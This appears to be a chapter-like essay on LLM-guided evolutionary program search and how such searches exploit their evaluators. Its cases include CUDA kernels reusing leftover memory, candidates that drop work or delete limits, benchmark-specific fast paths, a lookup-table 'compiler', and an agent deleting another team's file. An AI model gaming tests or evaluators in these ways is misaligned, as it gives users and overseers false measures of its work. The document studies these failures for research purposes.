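*AutoICE* (Luo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) evolves code. A language model reads a plain-English description and writes a small C program and its specification. A candidate earns one point if Frama-C, a tool for analyzing C programs, accepts it as well formed, and a second if Frama-C's provers show that the code meets the specification. The search combines and revises candidates until one has both points. In the best case, about 90% of attempts succeeded on 56 tasks, compared with 85% for a method that repeatedly repairs a single program. On 12 tasks with only a brief description, another model's success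 rate rose from 65% to 88%.

These points measure whether the program and the specification agree, but not whether either one matches the request. One of the tasks is to find the largest number in an array, and its specification requires the result to be at least as large as every element and equal to one of them. Without the second requirement, a program that always returned the largest integer C can store would earn full marks.

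A candidate can also become easier to prove if it has to handle fewer inputs. In the same example, one program passed after it was given another program's condition that the array must not be empty, along with some other repairs. That condition was sensible, because an empty array has no largest element. But a condition that no input can meet would let any program pass, since there would be no case left to prove. Luo and colleagues tell the model to stay consistent with the request, and they don't report any such cheating. Still, their 90% is the share of attempts that ended in a proof, and the share that ended in the right program could be lower.

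When the specification is fixed and strict, the difficulty is finding a better solution. Li and colleagues tried ShinkaEvolve on Korenblum's constant, a number in complex analysis for which mathematicians have only upper and lower bounds. Each candidate was a Lean proof of a lower bound, and the aim was to raise that bound above 0.3554. Of 103 evolved programs, 88 passed at the starting value, 15 failed and none improved the bound. The language model had mostly returned the original proof with cosmetic edits. Because the 88 passing candidates all had the same score, selection could not favor any of them over the others.

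Li and colleagues' own agent, which plans one change at a time, compiles the result and repairs its errors, did raise the bound, to 0.356565. Frank Wikström has since reached 0.4263 by a different method. The comparison between the agent and the evolutionary search isn't fair, because the evolutionary search ran once, without tools, and outside the experiments with matched computing budgets. But its run does show that an evaluator can accept no false results and still give a search no help.

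Lehre (2026), in *Agentic Algorithm Design*, works around the lack of partial credit by dividing the work into stages. A language model proposes an optimization algorithm, then writes a series of definitions and smaller claims that Lean must accept, ending with a bound on the algorithm's expected running time. The early stages reject designs that can't reach every possible solution or that ignore the feedback they receive. Nobody runs the algorithms to compare them. Twelve of 15 runs with leading models ended in a proved bound. On one problem, the generated algorithm's expected running time grows no faster than the square of the problem's size, while a standard evolutionary algorithm needs exponential time. When Lehre removed the stages and asked for an algorithm and a proof in one step, the model returned either the random search it had started from or a proof with gaps.

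### How far proof reached in 2026

AI systems now produce formal proofs in large numbers. Li and colleagues note that in October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-generated mathematical manuscripts at once, along with Lean formalizations. As this view would predict, mathematicians can rely on a result once Lean has checked it, even before anyone has explained it well, though they may still want the explanation. Li and colleagues describe a growing worry about results that may be correct but are hard for people to understand. In First Proof, a test of AI systems on research-level mathematics, even the strongest system got poor marks for exposition on about a third of its answers.

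Proof can also cover situations that simulations miss. Jain and colleagues designed one docking controller by hand and assumed a maximum thrust for its two thrusters. The controller may command a thrust below, within or above each thruster's range, which makes nine cases. A 942-line Lean file covers them all and guarantees docking within 641 steps. In simulations from the planned starting points, the thrusters never reached their limit, so only the proof covers what happens when they do.

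A proved claim can be much narrower than "this program is correct". For example, a proof that a software library can't crash with a memory error might cover only single-threaded programs and inputs up to a set size. Even in those cases, the library could return wrong answers.

### Speed and physics

A correct program may be too slow to use. One way to sort a list is to try every arrangement until one is in order. This method meets both parts of the sorting specification, and the proof is easy. But 20 different elements have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements, and checking them all at a billion per second would take 77 years.

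People can include speed in the specification, as Lehre did, but they then have to decide what to count. Lehre follows a convention in the field and counts only how often an algorithm evaluates a possible solution, not the computing it does between evaluations. This is reasonable when each evaluation requires an expensive experiment. Otherwise it is misleading, because an algorithm could have an excellent proved bound and still run for years. Lehre checked for this and found that nine of the twelve bounds were polynomial without relying on the uncounted computing.

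A proof about a machine also depends on a model of the physical world. A proof about the logic diagram of Thompson's tone circuit could not have shown that the circuit worked, because the diagram left out whatever the circuit used to measure time.

Jain and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. In their pursuit problem, one spacecraft has to stay close to another that is trying to get away. A simulation can test only some of the ways to escape, but their theorem covers all of them, up to a limit on the target's thrust. The theorem assumes that time passes in one-second steps. It also assumes that thrust during a step changes a spacecraft's speed but affects its position only from the next step, whereas real thrust also affects its position during that second.

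They therefore checked the designs again under a more accurate model. All 12 pursuit designs kept some guarantee, but the guaranteed radius grew by a factor of 2.9 to 4.7 for the six that had originally had the smallest radius, compared with at most 1.55 for the other six. In simulations with the better model, those six also strayed farther from the target than the rest. Every original theorem was true, but the search seems to have fitted the best designs to a simplification in the theorem, much as Thompson's search fitted a circuit to one chip. The theorem also sets no limit on the pursuer's own thrust, and in simulation these designs called for far more thrust than the limit Jain and colleagues used when they tested docking with realistic thrusters.

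The proofs are still useful because an engineer can read their assumptions and test those that look doubtful, which are far fewer than the ways a spacecraft might fail. But the tests are still necessary, and choosing them takes someone who understands the spacecraft, even if they don't understand the search that designed its controller.

### Checkers that a search has rewritten

The checker is sometimes the slowest part of a search, so researchers may want to evolve it too. Georgiev and colleagues mention that Nagda and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to prove results on hardness of approximation, which show that even nearly optimal answers to certain problems are hard to compute. The proofs depend on gadgets, small structures with special properties, and a better gadget gives a stronger result. Checking one gadget can take a very long time, so Nagda and colleagues had AlphaEvolve write a faster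 checker.

A search that rewards a fast checker might produce one that skips part of the check, so they ran the original checker on the gadgets they finally used. The fast checker could still have wrongly rejected a good gadget, but then they would have lost a candidate without publishing anything false. Any bad gadget it wrongly accepted might have wasted search time, but the original checker would have caught the mistake. The slow check is practical because only a few finalists need it. Jain and colleagues did much the same on a third problem, turning a spacecraft to face a given direction. They used quick, rounded arithmetic during the search and exact arithmetic on the winners, and the exact check confirmed all 158.

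If the slow checker is too slow even for the finalists, someone could try to prove that the fast checker always gives the same verdict. The specification for this proof is unusually easy to write because the slow checker already is one. If the proof succeeded, the fast checker would share any mistakes in the slow one.

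## Do language-model searches exploit their evaluators?

Most of the exploits described so far came from searches that changed programs at random, but since early 2025 several research groups have also found them in LLM-guided searches. Most of these groups described individual cases without counting them. The best evidence on frequency comes from IBM researchers, who checked whether the winning programs from hundreds of searches had done the task.

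### The AI CUDA Engineer

Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models, execute small programs called kernels. Programmers write kernels for Nvidia's GPUs with CUDA, a set of programming tools. Most AI researchers never write one, because they use PyTorch, a library that supplies kernels for common operations. A faster kernel makes a model cheaper to run.

In February 2025 Sakana AI, the company behind ShinkaEvolve, announced the AI CUDA Engineer. Language models translated PyTorch operations into CUDA kernels, and an evolutionary search then tried to make them faster. The newsletter Import AI (2025) quotes the company's claim of "speedups as high as 10—100x" over PyTorch. The evaluator had to time each kernel and check that its output was correct.

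Outside users examined the published kernels and could not confirm the speedups. Computers usually leave old data in memory until something overwrites it, and some of the kernels reused memory that already held the right answer. These kernels passed the correctness check without computing anything. Skipping the computation also made them very fast, which raised their scores.

Sakana then acknowledged that its system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code", according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). The company apologized and promised to revise its paper. Its project page now presents a different paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, which introduces a benchmark with more varied tests. The abstract reports that the new kernels outperform PyTorch's in practical applications,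 but it gives no overall figure to replace the original 10 to 100 times. We therefore know that some of the claimed speedups were false, but not how large the real ones were.

Sakana's staff knew the field well but still announced the results. Outsiders found the fault because they could run the kernels themselves. Nobody outside Google can do that with AlphaEvolve's data center rule.

### Loopholes in mathematical problems

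In their study of 67 mathematical problems, Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve found loopholes in the evaluator instead of genuine solutions. One cause was checking a condition only at separate points when it had to hold everywhere. Suppose a function must be positive for every *x* between 0 and 1, and the evaluator tests it at 0, 0.001, 0.002 and so on. The function cos(2000π*x*) passes because it equals 1 at all of these points, but it equals −1 halfway between each point and the next.

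Some of the mathematicians' experiments relied on answers from cheap language models, and the search exploited the unreliable ones. In other cases, the search tended toward trivial solutions that the mathematicians wanted to avoid.

Terence Tao, one of the mathematicians, described another case in a blog post reproduced as neonvagabond.xyz's *math discovery at scale*. The problem was to find polygons in which every vertex has four other vertices at the same distance from it. To allow for rounding, the evaluator accepted approximately equal distances, which can let in degenerate answers. For example, a polygon could have two clusters of four vertices, with the vertices in each cluster at most a billionth of a unit apart. The distances from any vertex to the four vertices in the other cluster would then differ by at most a billionth, so an evaluator with that tolerance would accept the polygon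 even though it doesn't solve the exact problem. Tao found AlphaEvolve "extremely good at locating" such exploits.

The 67-problem study is good evidence that exploits arise even when experts write the evaluators, but it doesn't show how often. Its conclusions don't give the number of problems that had loopholes or the scores before and after the repairs.

*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) reports a similar problem in algebraic geometry. The researchers used AlphaEvolve to evolve Python scripts, and some apparently perfect scores came from a weak set of tests or a defect in the scoring. The system's built-in charts helped them notice this. They conclude that an evolved function can only be interpreted together with the tests, features and penalties used to score it.

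Rounding need not leave a loophole if someone recomputes the final answer exactly. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to improve a program that looks for upper bounds on the matrix multiplication exponent, which describes how fast the work grows with the size of the matrices. Each candidate program ran for about five hours on a GPU, using rounded arithmetic, and returned a bound. A separate program then converted the solution to fractions and recomputed every quantity in exact arithmetic. Logarithms can't usually be written as fractions, so it replaced each one with a slightly larger or smaller fraction, whichever was safe for the inequality. A rounding error could therefore make the search miss a good candidate, but it couldn't make the final bound false.

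### Programs that left out the work

In *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), Cheng, Liu and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tried three open search systems on ten problems in computer systems research. They chose this field partly because its results seemed easy to verify. For example, they wrote that it is straightforward to check whether a load-balancing algorithm schedules all its tasks, but one of the exploits they reported came from a load-balancing problem.

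That problem involved a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its work among many smaller networks called experts. Popular experts need several copies, so the program had to decide how many copies of each to make and which GPUs should hold them. The score combined the program's speed with how evenly it spread the load. One candidate achieved an excellent balance by giving 97% of the experts zero weight. The researchers corrected this by requiring at least one copy of every expert, which suggests that the candidate had left most of the model off the GPUs. The best program they report balances the load no better than earlier ones, but it runs in 1.51 milliseconds, compared with 19.5 for the fastest earlier program.

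In a second problem, Cloudcast, the program had to find a cheap way to copy data to several cloud regions. One candidate cut the cost 90% by not sending some of the data. None of the valid programs beat the published human design, and even the best search method's plans cost about 10% more on average than that design.

A third problem was to place AI models on GPUs without exceeding the GPUs' memory. A candidate deleted the variable that held the memory limit, caught the error this caused and carried on without a limit. The best result that Cheng and colleagues report for this problem is 20.9% better than the published solution, so a real improvement was possible despite the flaw in the evaluator. In a fourth problem, some candidates skipped a whole stage of the evaluation.

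The candidates that deleted the memory limit and omitted the data were possible because the language model could rewrite the whole file. The Berkeley group saw more and subtler exploits in this setting than when the model could edit only marked sections. They don't give rates for the two settings, but the difference in access plausibly explains this, since a candidate can't delete a limit that lies outside the code it may change. FunSearch's ranking functions likewise couldn't change the code that built the cap sets.

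*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, a study of which parts of a language model's working memory to discard, reports an exploit that looks like a typing mistake. Each candidate ranked the stored tokens, or pieces of text, and was supposed to return only the highest-ranked ones. One change dropped the short piece of code that cut the list to the right length, so the candidate kept every token and received an artificially high score.

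One run of the search exploited its evaluator by keeping the whole memory, which is a nearly unbeatable strategy if the evaluator measures only how well the model answers questions. When rules had to discard 88% of the memory, the best evolved rule scored 84.6 on one model and the strongest existing rule scored 69.2, but the same model did better than either with its full memory. The researchers changed the evaluator to treat output of the wrong length as invalid. Their main result came from a different run. The study also found that a rule evolved to discard 12% of the memory transferred poorly, falling about 40 points behind existing rules when it had to discard 83%.

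The missing code matters because nothing suggests the language model was trying to cheat. Programmers often make slips like this, and most slips make a program worse. This one raised the score, so the search would tend to keep it.

### An audit of 600 runs

We know about these cases because somebody noticed them, so they can't show how common exploits are. The best figures so far come from *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), although the paper is mainly about how many tokens searches use. It examines 600 logged runs of OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve, with 40 runs of each search method on each of five tasks. Each run used GPT-5 mini and produced 200 candidates.

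For comparison, the same model wrote 8,000 programs for each task from the description alone, without seeing earlier attempts. The researchers gave both methods the same number of tokens and divided the best score from the search by the best score from this independent sampling. A ratio of 1 means the search did no better than asking the model the same question many times.

The most striking ratio was 5.06, for AdaEvolve on transaction scheduling. Database transactions often need to read or change the same data, and a good order reduces the time they spend waiting for one another. The winning program scheduled only three of the 300 transactions it was supposed to schedule. Its schedule finished almost immediately, and the evaluator never checked that every transaction was included. The program scored 21,277, while the best programs that scheduled every transaction scored about 4,400.

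When Oved and colleagues counted only programs that scheduled all 300, AdaEvolve's ratio fell to 1.02 and OpenEvolve's fell from 1.14 to 1.02. EvoX stayed at 1.04 because all 40 of its winning programs had done the whole task. AdaEvolve had looked about five times as good as the other methods before the audit, but afterwards the three ratios differed by at most 0.02.

They found similar faults in the evaluators for two other tasks. The table shows how many runs ended with a faulty program ranked first.

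| Task | What the evaluator accepted | Runs with such a winner | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | 3 of 300 transactions scheduled | 3 of 120 | highest ratio fell from 5.06 to 1.02 |
| Cloudcast | no data sent | 2 of 113 | less than 0.1% |
| Cloudcast | a false price | 2 of 113 | one ratio fell from 1.08 to 1.05 |
| Serving AI models (PRISM) | 2% of requests answered | 22 of 120 | removed before the comparison |
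| Circle packing | no faulty programs | 0 of 120 | none |
| Heilbronn triangle problem | no faulty programs | 0 of 120 | none |

The researchers found the faulty schedules by rerunning programs and counting the transactions. Only a candidate that would beat the best valid one so far could change the result, so they needed to rerun about six of the 200 candidates from each run.

Rerunning a program doesn't expose every exploit. The Cloudcast evaluator calculated the price of a plan from a description of the network that the candidate program supplied. A candidate could send all the data and still appear cheap by describing a network with lower prices. Rerunning these programs gave the researchers the same false price. They found the fault only by comparing the candidate's description with the real network.

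Across the three systems tasks, at most 29 of 353 winning programs were exploits, or about 8%. The average hides a large difference between tasks, from 2.5% for transaction scheduling to 18% for PRISM. Even the lower rate can ruin a comparison, because people who use these methods often make many runs and keep only the best result. If 2.5% of runs end in an exploit that beats every valid program, the chance of at least one in 40 runs is

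1 − 0.975⁴⁰ ≈ 64%.

In transaction scheduling, an exploit did come first for two of the three methods.

The logs also show directly that an exploit can spread through a population. In the worst transaction-scheduling run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates received the exploit's score. In three runs, exploits filled the entire upper part of the archive, so the researchers had no valid program to replace them with and dropped the runs. By contrast, the earlier audit of GenProg found many wrong patches but little evidence that selection multiplied them.

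The two geometry tasks served as controls. In the Heilbronn problem, the goal is to place points inside a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Its evaluator rejects an answer if any point is missing or lies outside the triangle. The circle-packing evaluator also checks the candidate's output. No exploits were found in 240 runs on these tasks. If exploits had been as common as in transaction scheduling, the chance of finding none would have been about 0.2%. This is strong evidence that these two evaluators were harder to exploit than the transaction-scheduling one, though two tasks can't show that every evaluator of this type is safe.

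The search still found good answers when its output was validated. With GPT-5 mini, its largest genuine advantages were all on the Heilbronn problem, where it beat independent sampling by 23% to 28%. On the other four tasks, it led by at most 5%, and in one case it was slightly behind.

The counts are probably too low, because the audit looked for particular faults, such as missing work and false prices, and would have missed other types of exploit. The three systems tasks also come from a collection built by the Berkeley group, so the IBM results are not fully independent of theirs. But the IBM results don't cast much doubt on the Berkeley group's own transaction schedules, which scored about 4,240 on average with the best method. Assuming both groups used the same scale, that is close to the best valid score in the IBM study and far below the exploit's score.

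### Do better models exploit less?

The IBM researchers repeated the three systems tasks with another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. All 118 winning transaction-scheduling programs they checked scheduled every transaction, but three winning Cloudcast programs gave false prices. The difference in transaction scheduling could easily be due to chance. If both models were equally prone to the exploit, all three transaction-scheduling cases would have come from GPT-5 mini about one time in eight.

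Both models are also much weaker than the strongest ones available in December 2026. For newer models, the best figures come from tests of agents rather than from evolutionary search. Agents carry out tasks for a user over many steps. Researchers in this area usually call exploits "reward hacking", as *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* does.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI safety company Gray Swan, reports how often agents cheated in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a rate of 62.8% for Google's earlier Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large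 file that another team was still using.

These figures show that a model can be strong without cheating often, but not that cheating falls steadily as models improve. Gray Swan dates its reports on Gemini 4 Hydrogen and GPT-6.2 Astra five days apart, yet one model cheated about 23 times as often as the other. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI or Anthropic, so differences in how companies train their models probably matter a lot. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) still found some cheating in every one of its capability tests, as its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports.

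A low exploit rate is also much less reassuring in a search than in a single task. If 0.8% of candidates were exploits, a search with 8,000 candidates would contain 64 on average.

A model may also cheat more once it has seen an exploit succeed. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. Vaid didn't test evolutionary search, but prompts in evolutionary search present successful exploits in much the same way, as high-scoring examples to build on. A model's cheating rate when it works alone may therefore be a poor predictor of how often it cheats once an exploit has entered the population.

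Training a model not to cheat also can't prevent exploits that begin as mistakes, like the missing piece of code in the cache study. Better models make fewer such mistakes, so they may well produce fewer exploits per candidate. But nobody has shown this for the newest models in an evolutionary search, and a model would have to be extremely reliable before its users could safely use a carelessly written evaluator.

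### Which evaluators failed

Many of the exploited evaluators measured how good a result was without checking that it was complete. Some measured how quickly a schedule finished but not whether it contained every transaction, and others measured how well a model answered questions but not how much memory it had kept. Omitting work usually saves time or money, so these evaluators gave high scores to programs they should have rejected.

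Other evaluators let the candidate influence something the score depended on. Sakana's kernels had access to memory that held the right answer, a Berkeley candidate could delete the memory limit, and the Cloudcast evaluator used prices the candidate supplied. By contrast, the two geometry evaluators in the IBM audit checked the candidate's actual output against the problem's conditions.

Whether a search can exploit its evaluator doesn't depend on whether the problem comes from mathematics or engineering. AlphaEvolve found loopholes in mathematical evaluators that tested a function at separate points or treated nearly equal distances as equal. In engineering, a transaction schedule is as easy to validate as a packing of circles, and the check in the IBM study only required counting to 300.

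Some conditions, such as a kernel's correctness on every possible input, are much harder to check. Without a proof, an evaluator can only test a sample of inputs, and a search can still find a program that works only on that sample.

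## Do high scores carry over to untested conditions?

Even an evaluator that measures every candidate correctly may test only some of the conditions people want to make claims about. Thompson's tone circuit, for example, passed its test but faltered when he heated the chip. For software, the untested conditions are usually other inputs and settings, so anyone relying on a score needs to know how often improvements carry over to them.

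### Faster kernels under new settings

In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) tested whether high scores carry over for kernels that run on the graphics processor of an Apple M1 Pro chip. Ten tasks came from scientific computing and 12 from cryptography. Gallego used three leading models, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, to try to speed up a simple starting kernel for each task.

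The search used the simplest kind of evolution, with one parent and one child. In each round, the model received the best kernel so far, the latest results and a short history, and wrote a new version. The new version replaced the parent only if it scored higher. Most runs lasted 10 to 15 rounds.

The search for each task used three configurations, such as three grid sizes. A kernel's score was the geometric mean of its speeds on them, each as a fraction of the chip's maximum, or zero if any output was wrong. For example, speeds of 10%, 20% and 40% would give a score of 20%, the cube root of 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.4. Gallego kept a fourth configuration out of the search and measured it only once, at the end. It differed from the others in size, arithmetic or data distribution. The instructions required kernels to read their settings as inputs and work for any values.

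Of the 65 completed runs, 53 produced a win, meaning a kernel at least 5% faster than the original on the measured configurations. Of these wins, 37 (70%) were also at least 5% faster on the held-out configuration, and 16 (30%) were not. If the wins are independent, the 95% confidence interval for this failure rate is about 20% to 44%.

Most of the failures were mild. Ten of the 16 kernels ran slower than the original on the held-out configuration, four ran at about the same speed, and two gave wrong answers. Eight of the ten slowdowns were 12% or less, and some may be noise. *Metal-Sci* (2026), Gallego's earlier paper on the scientific tasks, lists two kernels for a heat equation that were no faster than the original on the measured grids and ran 14% and 18% slower on the held-out grid.

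### Four ways to fit the measured settings

An AI auditor, Claude Fable 5, sorted the failures by cause, and Gallego reviewed its verdicts. A second AI grader that had not seen those verdicts agreed on 15 of 21 cases, so the causes are somewhat hard to tell apart.

Nine of the failed kernels had code tuned for the measured settings and neglected the rest. In one cryptographic task, every measured configuration had a parameter *d* equal to 2. Opus wrote a fast path for *d* = 2 and a general path for other values. The kernel ran at 8.14 times the original speed on the measured configurations, but at 0.90 times the original speed on the held-out configuration, where *d* was 3.

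Another of the nine contained no such branch. Opus rewrote a subroutine for a type of binary multiplication to look up partial results in a small table. In the measured configurations, each thread (one strand of the chip's parallel work) contained three copies of the subroutine, and the kernel ran at 2.10 times its original speed. In the held-out configuration, each thread contained 15 copies. The tables no longer fit in the chip's fastest memory, and the kernel ran at 0.34 times its original speed. Its answers were still correct, and reading the code for special cases would not have exposed the problem. This looks like neglect rather than a plan to cheat, because Opus never mentioned the held-out configuration in ten rounds of reasoning.

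Two kernels gave wrong answers because of code that had never run during the search. One of them, by Gemini, had to do arithmetic with either of two prime numbers, but the measured configurations used only one. Its code for the other prime contained a constant that was wrong by 5 in about 9 billion. The kernel was 36.5 times faster when measured but failed the held-out test.

Three kernels relied on a statistical feature of the measured data. One of them sorted points into buckets and added up each bucket. The points in the measured data were spread evenly, so Gemini assigned one worker to each bucket and achieved a speedup of 6.87x. In the held-out data, about 38% of the points fell into a single bucket. Most workers had to wait for the one handling that bucket, and the speedup fell to 1.02x.

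The remaining two failures were harmless because the held-out configuration already ran as fast as the chip's memory allowed, and a better kernel could not speed it up.

The kernels with Gallego's fourth kind of failure passed the held-out test, so they aren't among the 16. Three task descriptions revealed the held-out configuration by mistake, and four kernels contained code written specifically for it. One of these kernels ran 15.7 times faster on that configuration, but this doesn't show how it would perform on one the model had not been told about. Excluding these four leaves 33 of the 53 wins as clear transfers.

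Gallego reran these three tasks with and without the revealing text to find out whether the leak mattered. The four special cases that appeared with the text disappeared without it. In one task, GPT-5.5's held-out speedup of 2.31 became a slowdown to 0.68. But overall, seven of nine kernels passed with the text and eight of nine without it, so most of the models hadn't needed it.

These shortcuts appeared without any instruction to cheat. GPT-5.5 explained one of them by writing "since the benchmark sizes are already known". Many of these kernels did the intended task correctly and were just faster under some settings than others, though Gallego calls the result gaming. Speed under the right settings may be enough for a user. A company that will run a kernel at one size can measure it at that size, much as Google measured its scheduling rule in its own data centers.

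### The wins that transferred

In several tasks, one model's kernel transferred to the held-out configuration and another's did not. The table gives each kernel's speed relative to the original, first on the measured configurations and then on the held-out one.

| Task | A kernel that transferred | A kernel that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Binary multiplication | GPT-5.5: 4.25, then 4.49 | Opus: 2.10, then 0.34 |
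| The task with parameter *d* | GPT-5.5: 10.1, then 4.28 | Opus: 8.14, then 0.90 |
| Arithmetic with two primes | GPT-5.5: 46.0, then 27.2 | Gemini: 36.5, then wrong answers |
| Random sampling | Gemini: 10.7, then 17.6 | Opus: 10.6, then wrong answers |
| Fourier transform | Gemini: 1.19, then 1.20 | GPT-5.5: 2.95, then 0.23 |

A user could not have told from the measured scores which kernel to trust. In the sampling task, the two kernels scored almost the same, but on the held-out configuration one became even faster and the other returned wrong samples. The measured configurations had 8, 16 and 32 dimensions, and the held-out one had 24. The kernel that failed, written by Opus, had a separate version for each measured size and sent all other sizes to the version for 32, which gave wrong answers for 24.

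In other tasks, all three models' speedups carried over to new conditions. They sped up a calculation on one elliptic curve, a structure used in cryptography, by factors of 2.70, 1.77 and 1.72, and on a different curve by 2.71, 1.68 and 1.74. Opus's kernel takes the curve's prime as an input and uses it in every operation, so a different prime goes through the same code. For a plasma simulation, the speedups were 1.89, 2.89 and 1.93 on the original grid and 2.05, 2.91 and 1.86 on a new one.

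Some of the 37 transfers were only partial. Opus's kernel for sorting points into buckets was 8.36 times faster in the original measurement but only 1.18 times faster on the uneven data. This still counts as a transfer because the speedup exceeds 5%.

Chance also affects what a search finds. When Gallego repeated the run that produced the table-based subroutine, none of Opus's ten attempts beat the original. A repeat of the *d* = 2 run did produce a fast kernel, but it again slowed to 0.89 times the original speed on the held-out configuration. This time it slowed because Opus had improved the arithmetic for the measured prime but not for the other one.

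### How much a search can learn from its scores

Gallego also analyzes how far a search can raise a program's score without improving the program. Suppose a test set contains *N* cases drawn at random from the conditions the program will meet, and its score on each case falls within a range of width *B*. The program's true score is its average score over all those conditions.

If someone writes a single program without seeing any test results, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that its measured score exceeds its true score by more than *r*. For *N* test cases whose scores lie in a range of width *B*, that chance is at most e^(−2*N*r²/*B*²). Setting this bound equal to β gives a margin of *B*√(ln(1/β)/(2*N*)), which is 0.12*B* for 100 cases and β = 0.05.

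In a search, later programs depend on earlier results. Each comparison between parent and child has two possible outcomes, so it gives the search one bit of information about the test set. After *k* bits, the search can have followed only a limited number of paths, which together contain at most 2^(*k*+1) programs. The margin has to hold for all of them at once, so each program can have only a β/2^(*k*+1) chance of exceeding it. Substituting this for β gives

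*r* = *B*√(((*k* + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2*N*)).

With 100 cases and β = 0.05, the margin is about 0.23*B* after 10 bits and 0.60*B* after 100. On a scale from 0 to 100, a measured score of 80 would guarantee a true score of at least 57 after 10 bits, but only about 20 after 100. At 284 bits the margin exceeds the whole range, so even a perfect measured score would not guarantee a true score above 0.

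The kernel searches were far beyond that point. With three configurations and ten rounds, the margin is 1.33*B* even if each round reveals only one bit, and the models also saw exact speeds, which reveal more. Gallego would have needed about 530 randomly chosen configurations to guarantee a margin of 0.1*B* if the models had seen only comparisons.

A score without a useful guarantee may still be right, but Gallego shows that a search can raise it without improving the program. Suppose two kinds of case, A and B, are equally common in use, but a test set of eight happens to contain five of A and three of B. A program that gains 10 points on A and loses 10 on B is no better overall, but its average on this test set rises by (5 × 10 − 3 × 10)/8 = 2.5 points. Comparing its score with the original program's reveals which kind is more common in the test set, and a search can repeat this with other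 pairs and combine the results. In one example with 48 cases and six comparisons, this adds at least 3 points out of 100 on average, and about 14 in simulations, without any true improvement. Gallego checked the mathematics in Lean, assuming two standard inequalities.

This trick requires the program to detect which kind of case it has received. Gallego's kernels could easily do this because they take the settings as inputs. A held-out setting is easy to anticipate if there are only a few possibilities, such as the standard prime numbers in cryptography. But if the setting is one of 100,000 possible sizes, writing special code for a handful of them gains almost nothing.

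The theory covers less than the experiments because it assumes that test cases come from the same distribution as future use. A thousand more tests with *d* = 2 would shrink the margin for *d* = 2 but give no information about *d* = 3. The theory also can't rule out failures like that of the bucket kernel, which relied on evenly spread data without checking for any particular setting.

### Longer searches and whole systems

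*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, reports much higher failure rates. In that study, 73.8% of kernel optimizations and 46.8% of algorithmic ones improved scores on the visible tests but not on the hidden ones.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reprints the full study. Agents based on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 worked on 43 kernel tasks and 10 programming-contest problems for 100 steps each. For kernels, the visible test timed the kernel alone, and the hidden test timed the training of a whole AI model that used it. For the contest problems, the visible test used a few instances, and the hidden test used the full set.

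The share of kernel tasks with a visible gain exceeded the share with a real gain by 26.4 percentage points after 10 search steps and by 57.8 points after 100. Most of the real improvements seem to have come in the early steps, with later steps mainly raising the visible score.

Search length may explain part of the difference from Gallego's 30%. Most of Gallego's runs stopped after 10 to 15 rounds, and the workshop study's gap at 10 steps is similar to Gallego's failure rate. But the two figures measure different things, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

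The hidden tests also differ. Gallego timed the same kernel alone under a new setting, while the workshop study put each kernel into a much larger training program. If an operation takes 5% of the training time, making it twice as fast saves only 2.5%, and a small slowdown elsewhere can cancel that. The study counts any optimization as reward hacking if it raises speed on the visible test but not in training. Some of its cases may resemble Gallego's two harmless failures, where the hidden test could not show a real improvement. Others were worse, because a kernel that works alone may fail when training needs it to do more. The 73.8% is a good estimate of how often a speedup on the visible test did not speed up training, but not of how often agents cheated.

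How the two studies calculate their rates doesn't explain the difference. Gallego divides failures by wins, while the workshop study divides them by all optimizations, including any without a visible gain, which lowers its rate.

In their newer experiments, Zhao and colleagues found an extreme case of a search selecting the program that transferred worse. An agent had to write a compiler, which translates programs into instructions a processor can run. Early in the search, the agent produced a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later produced a 2,900-line table that matched the visible test programs to stored answers. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search kept it because of its higher score.

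Searches can also select for algorithms that do well in new conditions. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues evolved research agents, programs that direct a language model as it improves other code. Each agent could see some scores while it worked on a varied set of tasks, but the search graded it on hidden data. The search accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites. The final agent beat the original on four benchmarks that weren't used for selection, including one on weather forecasting, a subject none of the selection tasks had covered.

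The researchers also gave the agents a version of the kernel test with 38 combinations of kernel and AI model. The share of visible speedups that disappeared in training fell from 55% for the original agent to 32% for the final one, although the search had never selected for this. The rate was 39% for an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years. The difference between 32% and 39% is only about three cases, and the researchers can't say which rewrites caused the improvement. But the result shows that more search doesn't have to make transfer worse if agents are selected by their scores on data they never see.

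### Packing rules on new kinds of items

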